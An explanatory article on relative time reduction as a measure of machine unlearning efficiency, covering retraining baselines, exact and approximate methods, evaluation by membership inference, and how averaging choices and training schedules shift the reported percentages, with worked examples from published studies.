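# Relative time reduction as a measure of machine unlearning efficiency

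## Machine unlearning and why its cost is compared with retraining

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data from a model that has already trained on it. The surest method is to discard the model and train a new one without the data. Retraining takes a lot of time and computation, and researchers have been looking for methods that need less for more than a decade. Relative time reduction is the share of retraining's running time that an unlearning method saves, so a method that takes 10 minutes where retraining takes 100 scores 90%.

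Speed has been a goal of machine unlearning since Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015. They had in mind systems "capable of forgetting certain data and their lineages, completely and quickly", according to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026). Much of the work since then has been about how much completeness one can give up for speed.

### What people want removed

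Privacy law was the original motive for machine unlearning. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have their personal data erased, and Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, point to similar provisions in California and Canada. A company can quickly delete a customer's record from its database, but a model trained on that record may have memorised parts of it. Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022), in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning*, found the regulations vague about how far the duty of erasure extends to trained models.

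The other common motive for unlearning is to remove the influence of bad data, such as wrong labels, outdated records, or deliberately planted examples. In a typical poisoning attack, the attacker stamps a small pattern of white pixels on some training images and relabels them all as one class. The trained model then assigns that class to any image with the pattern and behaves normally otherwise. A developer who discovers the attack after training would like to remove its effect without retraining from scratch.

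The developer splits the training data into a forget set, which holds the examples to remove, and a retain set, which holds the rest. The unlearning ratio, r, is the forget set's share of the training data. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 18 unlearning methods, used 42,500 training images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The forget set held 4,250 of these images and the retain set held 38,250, so r was 10%.

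Researchers who work on large language models often use "unlearning" more loosely, to mean making a model refuse dangerous questions or stop talking about some person. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word for removing a precisely specified forget set, judged against a model retrained without it. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues would rather call that "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing whole concepts. Measuring the time saved relative to retraining requires a precisely specified forget set, because nobody can time a retraining run that excludes bomb-making knowledge until someone has listed the documents to leave out.

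### Why retraining is the reference

Retraining means training a new model from scratch on only the retain set. Researchers compare unlearning with retraining on both how the resulting model behaves and how much computation is needed.

A retrained model has never trained on the forget set, so it can't carry any influence from it. Its behaviour is therefore, by definition, that of a model without that data, and no measurement is needed to establish this. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) includes a formal proof that retraining achieves perfect unlearning, which it describes as immediate.

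Bourtoule and colleagues explain why it is hard to get the same result as retraining by subtracting the unwanted examples from the finished model. Training adjusts the model's weights in many small steps, each starting from the result of all the earlier ones, so an image used early affects every later step. The order of the examples and the starting weights are also random. Nobody has an accurate and efficient way to work out what one example contributed to a large neural network.

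Mercuri and colleagues wrote in 2022 that modern deep learning models could take several weeks and millions of dollars to train. A company that retrained its model whenever it received erasure requests would have to spend that time and money repeatedly. Unlearning is meant to avoid this, and Bourtoule and colleagues made "provably lower time than the baseline" one of their requirements for any new method, with retraining as the baseline.

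For privacy-driven deletion, an approximate method therefore has no purpose unless it is faster than retraining, because retraining is certain to produce the right model and the approximate method produces, at best, something similar. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) describes privacy-oriented unlearning as, at its core, "a computational problem". The organisers of the 2023 unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, applied the same reasoning when they set a hard limit on running time at roughly 20% of what retraining took (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, 2024).

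This argument holds only if retraining is possible and the forget set contains everything that needs to be removed. Retraining requires the retain set, which owners of deployed models often no longer have. The forget set is complete for an erasure request, because the request defines what to remove, but it is usually incomplete for poisoned data, because developers find only some of the poison and the rest stays in the retain set. Goel and colleagues manipulated 1% of a training set and found that retraining failed to remove the harm even when they had identified 80% of the manipulated examples. A different method, which dampens selected weights, removed one kind of poisoning with only 10% identified, although it lowered the model's general accuracy and failed completely on a second kind of manipulation. When some of the poison is unidentified, a method slower than retraining could still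 be worth running, because it might remove harm that retraining can't.

Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*. They think the field is pursuing the wrong goal, because a retrained model can still produce the output that somebody wanted gone. Generative models have reproduced copyrighted content that was never in their training data. The three researchers would prefer a model that trained on a person's data but comes with a statistical guarantee against revealing it, over one that never trained on the data but might reveal private facts anyway. They also point out that researchers usually check an unlearned model by comparing it with a retrained one, which requires the retraining that unlearning was supposed to avoid.

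If they are right about the target, retraining may not satisfy the request at all, and its running time would then measure how long a different task takes. This objection seems strong when the concern is harmful or infringing output, but weaker for erasure requests, where a person has asked for particular records to be removed and retraining does remove them. Yoon and colleagues add that blocking an output can leave the benefit of the data in place. A model trained on unauthorised worked solutions in mathematics may be blocked from repeating them and still be better at mathematics because of them.

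### Exact and approximate unlearning

Training involves randomness, so two runs of the same procedure on the same data give slightly different weights. Retraining can therefore produce a range of models, some more likely than others. Unlearning is exact when it produces the same models with the same probabilities as retraining. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) traces this goal back to Cao and Yang.

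Approximate unlearning only has to come close. The usual way to say how close borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting what a computation reveals about any one person's data. For every set R of possible models, it requires

Pr[retrained model is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model is in R] + δ,

and the same inequality with the two models swapped. Small values of ε and δ mean that an observer could hardly tell which route produced a given model. With ε = 0.1, for instance, e^ε is about 1.105, so no set of outcomes can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one route than under the other, apart from the small allowance δ. Setting both to zero gives exact unlearning back.

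The only known way to achieve exact unlearning in a deep neural network is to retrain the whole model or a separately trained part of it. Proofs of approximate unlearning mostly cover simpler models, such as linear ones. For the approximate methods applied to large networks, ε and δ are generally unknown, so researchers use experiments to assess how well the methods worked. Exact methods guarantee the result, so only the time savings of approximate methods need separate evidence that the forgetting took place.

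### What drives the cost of each kind of method

Sharded training is the best-known exact approach. SISA, the version by Bourtoule and colleagues, divides the training data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote. A deletion requires retraining only the models whose shards held the deleted examples, and saved checkpoints let that retraining start partway through. The amount of retraining depends on how many shards contain examples from the forget set, and if all of them do, sharding can lose its advantage.

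Fine-tuning on the retain set continues training the original model without the forget set, in the hope that the forget set's influence fades. Each pass takes about as long as a pass in retraining because it covers the same examples, so fine-tuning can save time only by making fewer passes.

Other methods compute their updates from the forget set. Gradient ascent adjusts the weights to increase the model's error on the forget examples, while random labelling trains the model on them with arbitrary labels. One pass over the forget set in the CIFAR-10 split above involves 4,250 images instead of 38,250, so these methods can be very fast when r is small, but they slow down as r grows. Many versions also train on the retain set to protect the model's accuracy, which takes up some of the time saved.

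The last group replaces repeated training steps with a single calculated one. Influence-function and Newton-step methods use second derivatives of the training error to estimate how the weights would have differed without the forget set, and shift the weights by that amount. Calculating the derivatives accounts for most of the computation, which grows quickly with the size of the model. Some of these methods also add random noise to hide any remaining error in the estimate.

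### Checking what the model has forgotten

The simplest check is accuracy on three groups of examples. Accuracy on the retain set and on test data (examples that no model trained on) measures utility, or whether the model still does its job. Accuracy on the forget set need not fall to zero, though newcomers tend to expect it to.

A model retrained without a particular cat photograph will usually still recognise the cat, because it learned about cats from thousands of other photographs. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues contrast this with a cat photograph mislabelled as a chair. A model answers "chair" for that picture only if it trained on it, so retraining without it changes the answer. Unlearning should therefore remove only the knowledge that came from the forget set itself, and the target for every measurement is the retrained model's score.

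Accuracy alone is a crude measure of forgetting. If the retrained model gets most of the forget set right anyway, its score is close to the original model's, and an unlearned model can score close to both without having forgotten much. Researchers therefore add a membership inference attack, which tests whether a model's outputs reveal which examples were in its training data. Such attacks work because models tend to be more confident, and to make smaller errors, on examples they trained on. In the basic version that Cadet and colleagues use, the tester collects the model's errors on forget examples and on an equal number of examples from outside the training data, then trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier does no better than chance, the forget set looks like data the model never trained on.

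Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *AMUN*, ran these checks on a mid-sized image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with a random 10% of the training images to forget. Their method, AMUN, fine-tunes the model on slightly altered forget images that the model already misclassifies. The attack score in the last column is 50 when the attack can't tell forget images from test images, and higher when it can.

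| Model | Forget accuracy (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Attack score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 94.49 | 100.00 | 94.33 | 50.00 |
| AMUN, using both sets | 95.45 | 99.57 | 93.45 | 50.18 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 95.16 | 96.64 | 92.21 | 52.08 |
| Random labels, forget set only | 100.00 | 100.00 | 94.45 | 61.85 |
| Gradient ascent, forget set only | 4.77 | 5.07 | 5.09 | 49.78 |

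For the retrained model, the forget set is just more test data, and its scores on the two differ by less than a fifth of a point. Random labelling forgot very little, since its model still classifies every forget image correctly and the attack succeeds against it fairly easily. Gradient ascent, by contrast, passes the attack, but only because it wrecked the model, which now does worse on all three groups than random guessing among ten classes would. It would still count as a success if judged only by the attack score or by how low its forget accuracy is. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues avoid this by averaging the distance from the retrained model across all four numbers. The average distance is 68.53 points for gradient ascent and 0.62 for AMUN.

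These checks sometimes barely distinguish the methods. In one comparison in *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025), with 1% of the data to forget, every method had a utility score between 85.2% and 85.7% and an attack score within about one percentage point of 50%. The running times differed much more. Retraining took 17.21 seconds, the approximate methods took between 1.2 and 1.5 seconds, and sharded training took 36.36 seconds, about twice as long as retraining.

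## From two running times to a percentage

Relative time reduction starts from two measurements on the same hardware, the unlearning time T_u and the retraining time T_r. Researchers combine them into a single figure in three ways:

- cost share = T_u ÷ T_r
- relative time reduction = 1 − T_u ÷ T_r, as a percentage
- speed-up factor = T_r ÷ T_u

In the comparison from *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees*, retraining took 17.21 seconds and the fastest approximate methods took about 1.2 seconds. These methods therefore needed 7% of retraining's time, a relative time reduction of 93%, and ran about 14 times as fast. Sharded training took 36.36 seconds, or 211% of retraining's time, which gives a relative time reduction of −111% and a speed-up factor of 0.47.

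A negative reduction means that retraining would have been quicker. The reduction cannot exceed 100%, because no method can save more than all of the retraining time, but it has no lower limit. A method that takes ten times as long as retraining scores −900%.

Each of the three figures determines the other two. With the reduction written as a fraction, the speed-up factor is 1 ÷ (1 − reduction), and the reduction is 1 − (1 ÷ speed-up). The table applies these conversions to a model that takes 100 hours to retrain.

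| Cost share | Relative time reduction | Speed-up factor | Unlearning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200% | −100% | 0.5 | 200 hours |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 100 hours |
| 50% | 50% | 2 | 50 hours |
| 20% | 80% | 5 | 20 hours |
| 10% | 90% | 10 | 10 hours |
| 5% | 95% | 20 | 5 hours |
| 1% | 99% | 100 | 1 hour |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 1,000 | 6 minutes |

None of the three figures can be turned back into hours without one of the original times, because a 90% reduction could save nine seconds or nine days.

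### Why 99% and 99.9% are far apart

The percentage makes large differences in speed between fast methods look small. Reductions of 90%, 99% and 99.9% correspond to methods that run 10, 100 and 1,000 times as fast as retraining. Increasing the reduction from 90% to 99% makes a method ten times as fast, whereas the same nine-point increase from 0% makes it only about 1.1 times as fast.

Rounding therefore matters more as the percentage rises. If a paper rounds to the nearest whole number, 50% covers speed-ups from 1.98 to 2.02, a negligible range, but 99% covers speed-ups from 67 to 200. Two methods that both score 99% could differ threefold in running time, so figures above about 95% should have at least one decimal place and preferably be reported with the times themselves.

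The percentage gives a better impression than the speed-up factor to someone who pays for computing by the hour and rarely deletes anything. With a 100-hour retraining run and one deletion request, going from 90% to 99% saves another nine hours, while going from 99% to 99.9% saves another 54 minutes, even though both steps multiply the speed by ten. Such a person might not care about the second step at all.

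The speed-up factor is more useful when requests queue up. With a speed-up factor of 10, 100 or 1,000, a machine that handles requests one at a time could process that many in the 100 hours one retraining run takes. Mercuri and colleagues point out that Brophy and Lowd measured efficiency this way, by counting how many examples a method could unlearn in the time retraining needed to remove one.

### The same comparison under other names

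The literature has no standard terms for these figures. Mercuri and colleagues define "efficiency" as T_r ÷ T_u, which is the speed-up factor. They report results for SISA, the sharded method, with 20 shards and 50 slices per shard. A slice is a portion of a shard, and training saves a checkpoint after each one. SISA's efficiency was 4.63 for eight deletion requests on a dataset of purchases, which converts to a relative time reduction of 78.4%. It was 2.45 (59.2%) for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers and 1.36 (26.5%) for 39 requests on ImageNet, a large image collection.

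Zuo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Through Fine-Grained Model Parameters Perturbation*, use the term "acceleration ratio". They add noise to a small selection of the model's weights, fine-tune on the retain set, and compare the model's convergence time with the retraining time.

The abbreviation "RTR" is more likely to cause errors. *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (Balordi, Stella and colleagues, 2025) uses it for "Recovery Time Ratio", defined as unlearning time divided by retraining time. Lower values of this ratio are better, which is the opposite of relative time reduction. The paper is about federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without handing over their data.

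Suppose a method has a Recovery Time Ratio of 0.1. A reader who takes "RTR" to mean relative time reduction will think that the method saved 10% of retraining's time, when it saved 90%. The reader can't detect the mistake from the value alone, because both quantities lie between 0 and 1 for any method that is faster than retraining. The two readings agree at 0.5, but below that the error grows as methods improve. At 0.01, the misreading makes a method that is 100 times as fast as retraining look almost useless. Speed-up factors are harder to misread, since any value above 1 means that the method was faster than retraining.

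### A worked example from image classification

*Leveraging Distribution Matching to Make Approximate Machine Unlearning Faster* (Khan, 2025) gives a full set of running times to practise on. It uses two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, with three datasets of small images: CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and CINIC-10. The main experiments remove either one whole class or, in what Khan calls uniform forgetting, a random 10% of the training images. They ran on a single Nvidia RTX 3070, a consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory.

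Khan compares retraining with five existing unlearning methods. The simplest, CF, fine-tunes the model on the retain set. CF is short for "catastrophic forgetting", the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned from data they are no longer trained on. L1-sparsity adds a penalty that pushes weights towards zero during fine-tuning, and pruning removes some weights. The last two methods use distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. Bad Distillation trains the model to imitate an incompetent model on the forget set, while SCRUB trains it to move away from the original model's outputs on the forget set and stay close to them on the retain set.

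Khan then proposes two ways to speed such methods up. The first, Blend, shrinks the retain set by grouping similar images within each class and merging each group into one image, unless the group contains images to forget. The second changes the loss minimised during fine-tuning. Khan calls plain fine-tuning with this change A-CF, or accelerated CF.

A-CF squares the average error on each batch of images, which multiplies the gradient by twice the current error and so strengthens the effect of large errors and weakens that of small ones. It also adds a penalty for any difference between the model's errors on forget images and its errors on unseen images of the same classes, the difference that a membership inference attack relies on. With both changes, about one pass through the data was enough for competitive results.

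The table shows the running times for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 10% uniform forgetting. These times exclude Blend, whose preparation time Khan measures separately. The final column compares A-CF with each of the other methods.

| Method | Time (s) | Reduction against retraining | Speed-up over retraining | Reduction from switching to A-CF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 1,132 | 0% | 1.0 | 93.3% |
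| Plain fine-tuning (CF) | 562 | 50.4% | 2.0 | 86.4% |
| L1-sparsity | 348 | 69.2% | 3.3 | 78.1% |
| Bad Distillation | 276 | 75.7% | 4.1 | 72.3% |
| SCRUB | 236 | 79.2% | 4.8 | 67.7% |
| Pruning | 234 | 79.3% | 4.8 | 67.4% |
| A-CF | 76 | 93.3% | 14.9 | 0% |

Plain fine-tuning took almost exactly half as long as retraining, presumably because it made half as many passes. A-CF took 76.24 seconds, or 6.7% of retraining's 1,132.22 seconds. Pruning's percentage was only 14 points higher, but pruning took three times as long as A-CF.

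### Savings against a different baseline

Khan writes in the summary of contributions that the new training objective cuts time by 76.82% "compared to baseline methods". This cannot be the saving against retraining, because A-CF saved between 91.5% and 93.9% of retraining's time in all eight of Khan's single-round comparisons, which covered two classifiers, two datasets and two kinds of forget set.

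The 76.82% must instead come mainly from comparisons with other unlearning methods, although Khan does not explain how the average was calculated. Across all eight comparisons, the plain average of A-CF's savings against the five existing unlearning methods is about 75%. Including retraining as a sixth baseline raises the average to about 78%, so the published figure lies between the two.

A-CF needs about a third of pruning's time, even though its 76.82% in the summary is lower than pruning's 79.3% in the table. The two percentages have different baselines. Pruning's measures a saving from the 1,132 seconds of retraining, while A-CF's mostly measures savings from methods that had already cut that time by half or more.

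A method's time as a share of retraining time is its share of a baseline's time multiplied by that baseline's share of retraining time. A-CF took 32.6% of pruning's time, and pruning took 20.7% of retraining's, so A-CF took 6.7% of retraining's time, which matches the 93.3% reduction. The percentage reductions cannot be added, because plain fine-tuning saves 50.4% against retraining and A-CF saves 86.4% against plain fine-tuning, which would give an impossible total of 136.8%.

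The word "faster" is also ambiguous. Khan describes unlearning with both proposals combined as 84.61% faster, and elsewhere as cutting the time by 84.6%. The second wording clearly means a speed-up of 6.5 times over the baseline, whatever that is. But "84.61% faster" could also mean that the speed rose by 84.61%, which would be a speed-up of only 1.85 times and a time reduction of 46%. Stating the reduction in time and naming the baseline removes both ambiguities.

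### Averaging over several datasets

Papers usually test a method on more than one dataset and report an average, and the choice of average can change the result a lot. For example, a method might take 500 seconds on a large dataset where retraining takes 1,000, and 0.1 seconds on a small dataset where retraining takes 10. It would save 50% of the retraining time on the first and 99% on the second, with speed-ups of 2x and 100x.

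The table summarises those four times in four ways. It also includes a rival method that takes 100 seconds on the large dataset and 1 second on the small one, and so saves 90% on both.

| Way of averaging | First method | Rival method |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled saving (add up the seconds, then divide) | 50.5% | 90% |
| Mean of the two savings | 74.5% | 90% |
| Geometric mean of the two speed-ups | 14.1 times | 10 times |
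| Mean of the two speed-ups | 51 times | 10 times |

Converted to percentages, the four summaries of the first method are 50.5%, 74.5%, 92.9% and 98.0%. The ranking also changes, with the rival ahead on both averages of savings and the first method ahead on both averages of speed-ups. The arithmetic is correct, so the averages must disagree because they measure different things.

The pooled saving is the share of total retraining time that a method saves when it handles one request on each dataset. Retraining would take 1,010 seconds in all and the first method takes 500.1, so the saving is 50.5%. The small dataset hardly affects this figure, because no method could save more than 10 seconds there.

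The mean of the two savings gives the datasets equal weight, however long they take. It is the expected percentage saving on a dataset picked at random from the pair. It also equals the overall saving for one particular workload, in which retraining takes as long in total on the small dataset as on the large one. That workload has 100 requests on the small dataset for each request on the large one. Retraining would then take 2,000 seconds and the first method 510, a saving of 74.5%.

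The mean speed-up of 51 is the overall speed-up for a much stranger workload, in which the total *unlearning* time is the same on both datasets. On the small dataset, 500 seconds of unlearning is enough for 5,000 requests. One small dataset on which the method is almost instantaneous can therefore make the average speed-up very large, even though someone with an even mix of requests would see a speed-up of about 2.

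In these workloads, the first method takes 400 seconds longer than the other on each large request and saves 0.9 seconds on each small one, so it is faster overall only when there are at least 445 small requests for each large one. Using an average to choose between the methods therefore requires an assumption about the mix of requests.

### Is the geometric mean a way out?

The geometric mean of n values is the nth root of their product. For speed-ups of 2 and 100, it is the square root of 200, or 14.1. Its use for this kind of data dates to an argument among computer engineers in the 1980s. They tested machines on sets of programs and usually divided each running time by that of a reference machine.

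Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, argued that taking the ordinary mean of such ratios leads to mistaken conclusions, and recommended the geometric mean instead. The textbook supplement *Choosing the Right Mean* illustrates the problem with two computers, A and B, where B takes ten times as long as A on one program and a tenth as long on another. The ordinary mean of 10 and 0.1 is 5.05, so whichever machine is used as the reference looks 5.05 times as fast as the other. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases, so by that measure the machines are equally fast.

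Unlearning research has this difficulty even though retraining is a natural reference. Averaging T_r ÷ T_u instead of T_u ÷ T_r amounts to swapping the reference, which is why the two hypothetical methods above changed places. The geometric mean ranks them the same way with either ratio. Retraining times also cancel out when it is used to compare two methods, so the first method's figure would still be 1.41 times the second's if both retraining times were wrong.

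Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". He reasoned that the machine that finishes the work first is faster, so a good summary must follow total time. He reused an example from Fleming and Wallace in which one program makes up 60% of the workload and another 40%. Processor X takes 20 and 40 units of time on the two programs, and processor Y takes 10 and 80. The weighted average time is 28 for X and 38 for Y, so Y is slower. The weighted geometric means are 26.4 and 23.0, which makes Y look faster.

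Smith's remedy was to add up the times before dividing by the reference. Hoefler (2017) makes the same point in lecture slides by comparing two compilers. Code from the second compiler runs 20% faster on three tests and 20% slower on the fourth. It is 10% faster by the ordinary mean and 8% faster by the geometric mean, but 10% slower in total time because the fourth test takes much longer than the others. Hoefler, whose slides draw on *Scientific Benchmarking of Parallel Computing Systems* (Hoefler and Belli, 2015), gives the rule that the ordinary mean is only for costs. That includes seconds but excludes savings and speed-ups, which are ratios.

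Smith's argument seems stronger for a measure meant to show how much time unlearning saves. If the mix of requests is known, only the pooled saving for that mix, of these figures, corresponds to a computing bill. The geometric mean is still a reasonable way to rank methods when the mix is unknown, as long as readers don't mistake "14 times" for the speed-up they will get.

### What a published average can hide

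A pooled figure has its own weakness because slow datasets dominate it. In *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning*, Partohaghighi, Marcia and colleagues (2026) report what they call a macro-average. They time each combination of a dataset and a way of choosing the forget set, average the seconds with equal weight for each combination, and divide retraining's average by the method's. They say they do this to avoid giving large datasets too much weight.

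Equal weighting only partly achieves this. It stops a dataset from counting more because it has more examples, but it still averages seconds. A combination that takes ten hours to retrain will dominate one that takes a minute, and the result is the same as the pooled figure.

AGU, one of the methods in the study, updates each weight according to how strongly it affects the model's error on the forget set. SRAGU, the study's new method, does the same but makes smaller updates in layers whose weights look unstable. In the macro-average, retraining took 18,472 seconds, AGU took 788 and SRAGU took 1,205. Relative to retraining, AGU therefore reduced the time by 95.7% and SRAGU by 93.5%.

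On CIFAR-10 alone, with a deliberately difficult forget set of 10%, SRAGU was faster than AGU, the reverse of their order on average. Retraining took 3,600 seconds, while AGU took 602 (a reduction of 83.3%) and SRAGU took 210 (94.2%). SRAGU needed about a third as many gradient calculations as AGU. Since the average retraining time was more than five times that for CIFAR-10, slower combinations must have decided the overall ranking. Someone unlearning at CIFAR-10's scale who relied on the average would have picked the slower method.

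The choice of average matters much less when a method saves a similar proportion of time in every comparison. In Khan's eight comparisons, A-CF's speed-up over retraining ranged only from 11.8 to 16.4, and all four ways of averaging give a relative time reduction between 93.0% and 93.4%. Readers can check this because Khan reports every method's running time in seconds for each comparison. They can also use a table of times to calculate the saving for their own mix of requests, which they cannot do from an average percentage.

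## How the retraining time moves the percentage

An unlearning method that takes 60 seconds saves 98.3% of the time if retraining takes an hour, but only 90% if retraining takes ten minutes. Its relative time reduction therefore depends on the retraining time as much as on the method. Retraining time depends on the model, the amount of data, the unlearning ratio and the training schedule, and in most experiments the researchers choose all four.

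### What determines the retraining time

Developers often train a neural network for a set number of epochs, each of which is one pass through the training data. If the full training set has N examples, a retraining epoch covers the (1 − r) × N examples in the retain set. The retraining time is then

T_r = fixed overhead + epochs × (1 − r) × N × cost per example.

Fixed overhead is time that doesn't depend on the amount of data, such as starting the software and setting up the model. The time per example is how long the hardware takes to process one example once, which depends mainly on the size of the model. With 50,000 examples, r at 10% and 100 epochs, retraining processes 45,000 examples 100 times each, or 4.5 million in total. At a quarter of a millisecond each, processing them takes about 19 minutes.

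Bourtoule and colleagues checked whether training time is proportional to the number of examples processed. They increased the training data in steps of 10% of the dataset and timed each size five times on one graphics card. Training time rose linearly, within measurement error, for photographs of house numbers and for purchase records. They found the same for handwritten digits. This let them measure SISA's unlearning time by counting the examples it had to retrain on, which avoids the noise that hardware and software add to running times.

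Retraining time was also nearly proportional to the number of images in Khan's experiments with Blend, which merges similar images to shrink the retain set. Retraining ResNet-18 on 60.2% of the usual number of CIFAR-10 images took 58.7% of the usual time, and retraining it on 20.0% took 19.7%. Retraining ResNet-50 on 2.2% of the usual number of house-number images took 2.2% of the usual time, 71 seconds instead of 3,177, so the fixed overhead in that run can't have been more than about three seconds.

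A few seconds of overhead barely changes the percentage saved when retraining takes an hour, but it can limit the saving when retraining is very short. In the comparison where retraining took 17.21 seconds, one second of unavoidable overhead would cap any method's saving at 94.2%.

Example-passes are a safer unit than epochs, because epochs can differ in length. When SISA uses slices, it trains on the first slice, then adds the others one at a time, so its early epochs are short. With 50 slices, it needs 1.96 times as many epochs as ordinary training to process the same number of examples.

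### When the time is not proportional to the data

The formula assumes the number of epochs stays the same as the forget set grows. Some developers instead train for a fixed number of steps, each of which updates the weights on one batch of examples. Retraining then takes the same time whether r is 1% or 50%, because a smaller retain set only means that each example is used more often.

Some training runs use early stopping, which ends training once accuracy on a validation set stops improving. A smaller retain set provides fewer updates per epoch, so the model may need more epochs to reach its best accuracy, and retraining time may fall by less than the formula predicts. Removing mislabelled examples could have the opposite effect, because the remaining data may be easier to learn. With early stopping, nobody can know the retraining time for certain without retraining.

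The formula can fail for graph neural networks even when the number of epochs is fixed. These models classify the nodes (items) in a network using the links between them. In *Graph Unlearning*, Guan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained theirs for 1,600 epochs and removed between 20% and 80% of the training nodes. One of their datasets, Cora, is a citation network with 2,708 nodes, of which at most 440 were available for training. In their formula for retraining, a removed node no longer counts towards the error but stays in the graph, so each epoch still processes all 2,708 nodes. Retraining should therefore take nearly as long at r = 80% as at r = 20%.

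### Three methods against the same schedule

Suppose that retraining takes 100 epochs, that there is no fixed overhead, and that unlearning processes each example as quickly as retraining does. The cost per example then cancels out, and the saving depends only on the number of example-passes. Three kinds of method behave very differently:

- (a) The first fine-tunes the model for ten epochs on the retain set. Its cost share is 10 ÷ 100, or 10%.
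- (b) The second trains for ten epochs on the forget set alone, as gradient ascent might. Its cost share is 0.1 × r ÷ (1 − r).
- (c) The third does a fixed job of 100,000 example-passes, such as 200 steps with 500 examples each. Its cost share is 1,000 ÷ ((1 − r) × N).

| Training examples | r | (a) Ten epochs on the retain set | (b) Ten epochs on the forget set | (c) Fixed job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
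| 50,000 | 1% | 90% | 99.9% | 98.0% |
| 50,000 | 10% | 90% | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| 50,000 | 50% | 90% | 90% | 96.0% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 90% | 98.9% | 77.8% |

Fine-tuning saves 90% in every row because the percentage depends only on the two epoch counts. A researcher who found the same 90% reduction on six datasets would learn nothing more about the method's speed.

As r grows, training on the forget set takes longer and retraining takes less time. The two times are equal at r = 10/11, or about 91%, where the retain set is a tenth of the size of the forget set. A method that trains on both sets for ten epochs would take 0.1 ÷ (1 − r) of the retraining time. It would save 88.9% at r = 10% and 80% at r = 50%, and would break even at r = 90%.

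The fixed job takes as long with 50,000 examples as with 5,000, but its saving falls from 97.8% to 77.8% because retraining on the smaller dataset takes a tenth of the time. It would save nothing at about 1,111 examples and 99.9% at a million. A test on a small dataset can therefore make such a method look slower than fine-tuning when it would be far faster at the scale where someone might use it.

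These results change if retraining runs for a fixed number of steps. Suppose it always makes 5 million example-passes, as many as 100 epochs on all 50,000 images. At r = 50%, ten epochs on either the retain set or the forget set would then save 95% instead of 90%. Training on the forget set would never reach a break-even point, because even at r close to 100% it would take only a tenth as long as retraining.

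Changing the number of retraining epochs is the easiest way to move the percentage. If the researchers retrain for 200 epochs instead of 100, the saving from fine-tuning rises from 90% to 95%, although fine-tuning still makes ten passes and produces the same model. The other jobs' times also halve as shares of the retraining time, so the saving from the fixed job on 5,000 examples rises from 77.8% to 88.9%. The extra 100 epochs may improve the retrained model's accuracy a little or not at all.

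### Fixed schedules in published results

In all eight of Khan's single-round comparisons, plain fine-tuning took between 49.6% and 50.6% of the retraining time. Khan's paper doesn't give the epoch counts, but the experiments with Blend support the explanation that fine-tuning ran for half as many epochs as retraining. After Blend had shrunk the retain set, fine-tuning took between 49.8% and 50.0% of the time needed to retrain on the same reduced data, even though the retraining times ranged from 23 seconds to 52 minutes. If fine-tuning had stopped once the model had forgotten enough, the ratio would probably have varied more.

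The other methods show similar regularity. The table gives the range of each method's cost share over the four comparisons for each model.

| Method | Cost share, ResNet-18 | Cost share, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning (CF) | 49.6–50.6% | 49.8–50.0% |
| L1-sparsity | 30.8–31.4% | 40.4–41.2% |
| Bad Distillation | 24.3–24.9% | 38.3–38.6% |
| SCRUB | 20.8–21.1% | 21.2–21.4% |
| Pruning | 20.6–20.8% | 20.2–20.5% |
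| A-CF | 6.6–8.5% | 6.1–6.7% |

The dataset and the kind of forget set made little difference to any of these methods, as one would expect if each method ran for a set fraction of the retraining schedule. The eight comparisons mostly repeat one ratio per method, or two where the model made a difference, so they are much weaker evidence about speed than eight independent measurements would be.

A shorter schedule would have given plain fine-tuning a larger saving in Khan's experiments, but the model would still have had to forget enough. When the forget set was a random 10% of CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned ResNet-18 still classified 93.3% of the forget images correctly, compared with 87.5% for the retrained model. It had forgotten too little even with half the retraining time, and a shorter run would probably have forgotten less. When the forget set was a whole class, fine-tuning reduced accuracy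 on that class to zero, so a shorter run might have been enough. The 50% saving comes from one schedule, and a search for the shortest adequate schedule could give a different figure for each kind of forget set.

### Larger forget sets

Partohaghighi and colleagues measured running times on CIFAR-10 at four unlearning ratios, using ResNet-18 and deliberately difficult forget sets. Besides SRAGU, AGU and SCRUB, their comparison included SalUn, which concentrates its updates on weights that matter for the forget set, and Boundary Unlearning, which shifts the model's boundaries between classes. The times give these relative time reductions:

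| Method | r = 10% | r = 30% | r = 50% | r = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAGU | 94.2% | 86.1% | 66.0% | −7.0% |
| SCRUB | 87.8% | 72.1% | 34.0% | −110.0% |
| SalUn | 86.2% | 69.6% | 28.0% | −128.0% |
| Boundary Unlearning | 85.0% | 67.1% | 22.0% | −148.0% |
| AGU | 83.3% | 63.6% | 13.0% | −176.0% |
| *Retraining time* | *3,600 s* | *2,800 s* | *2,000 s* | *1,000 s* |

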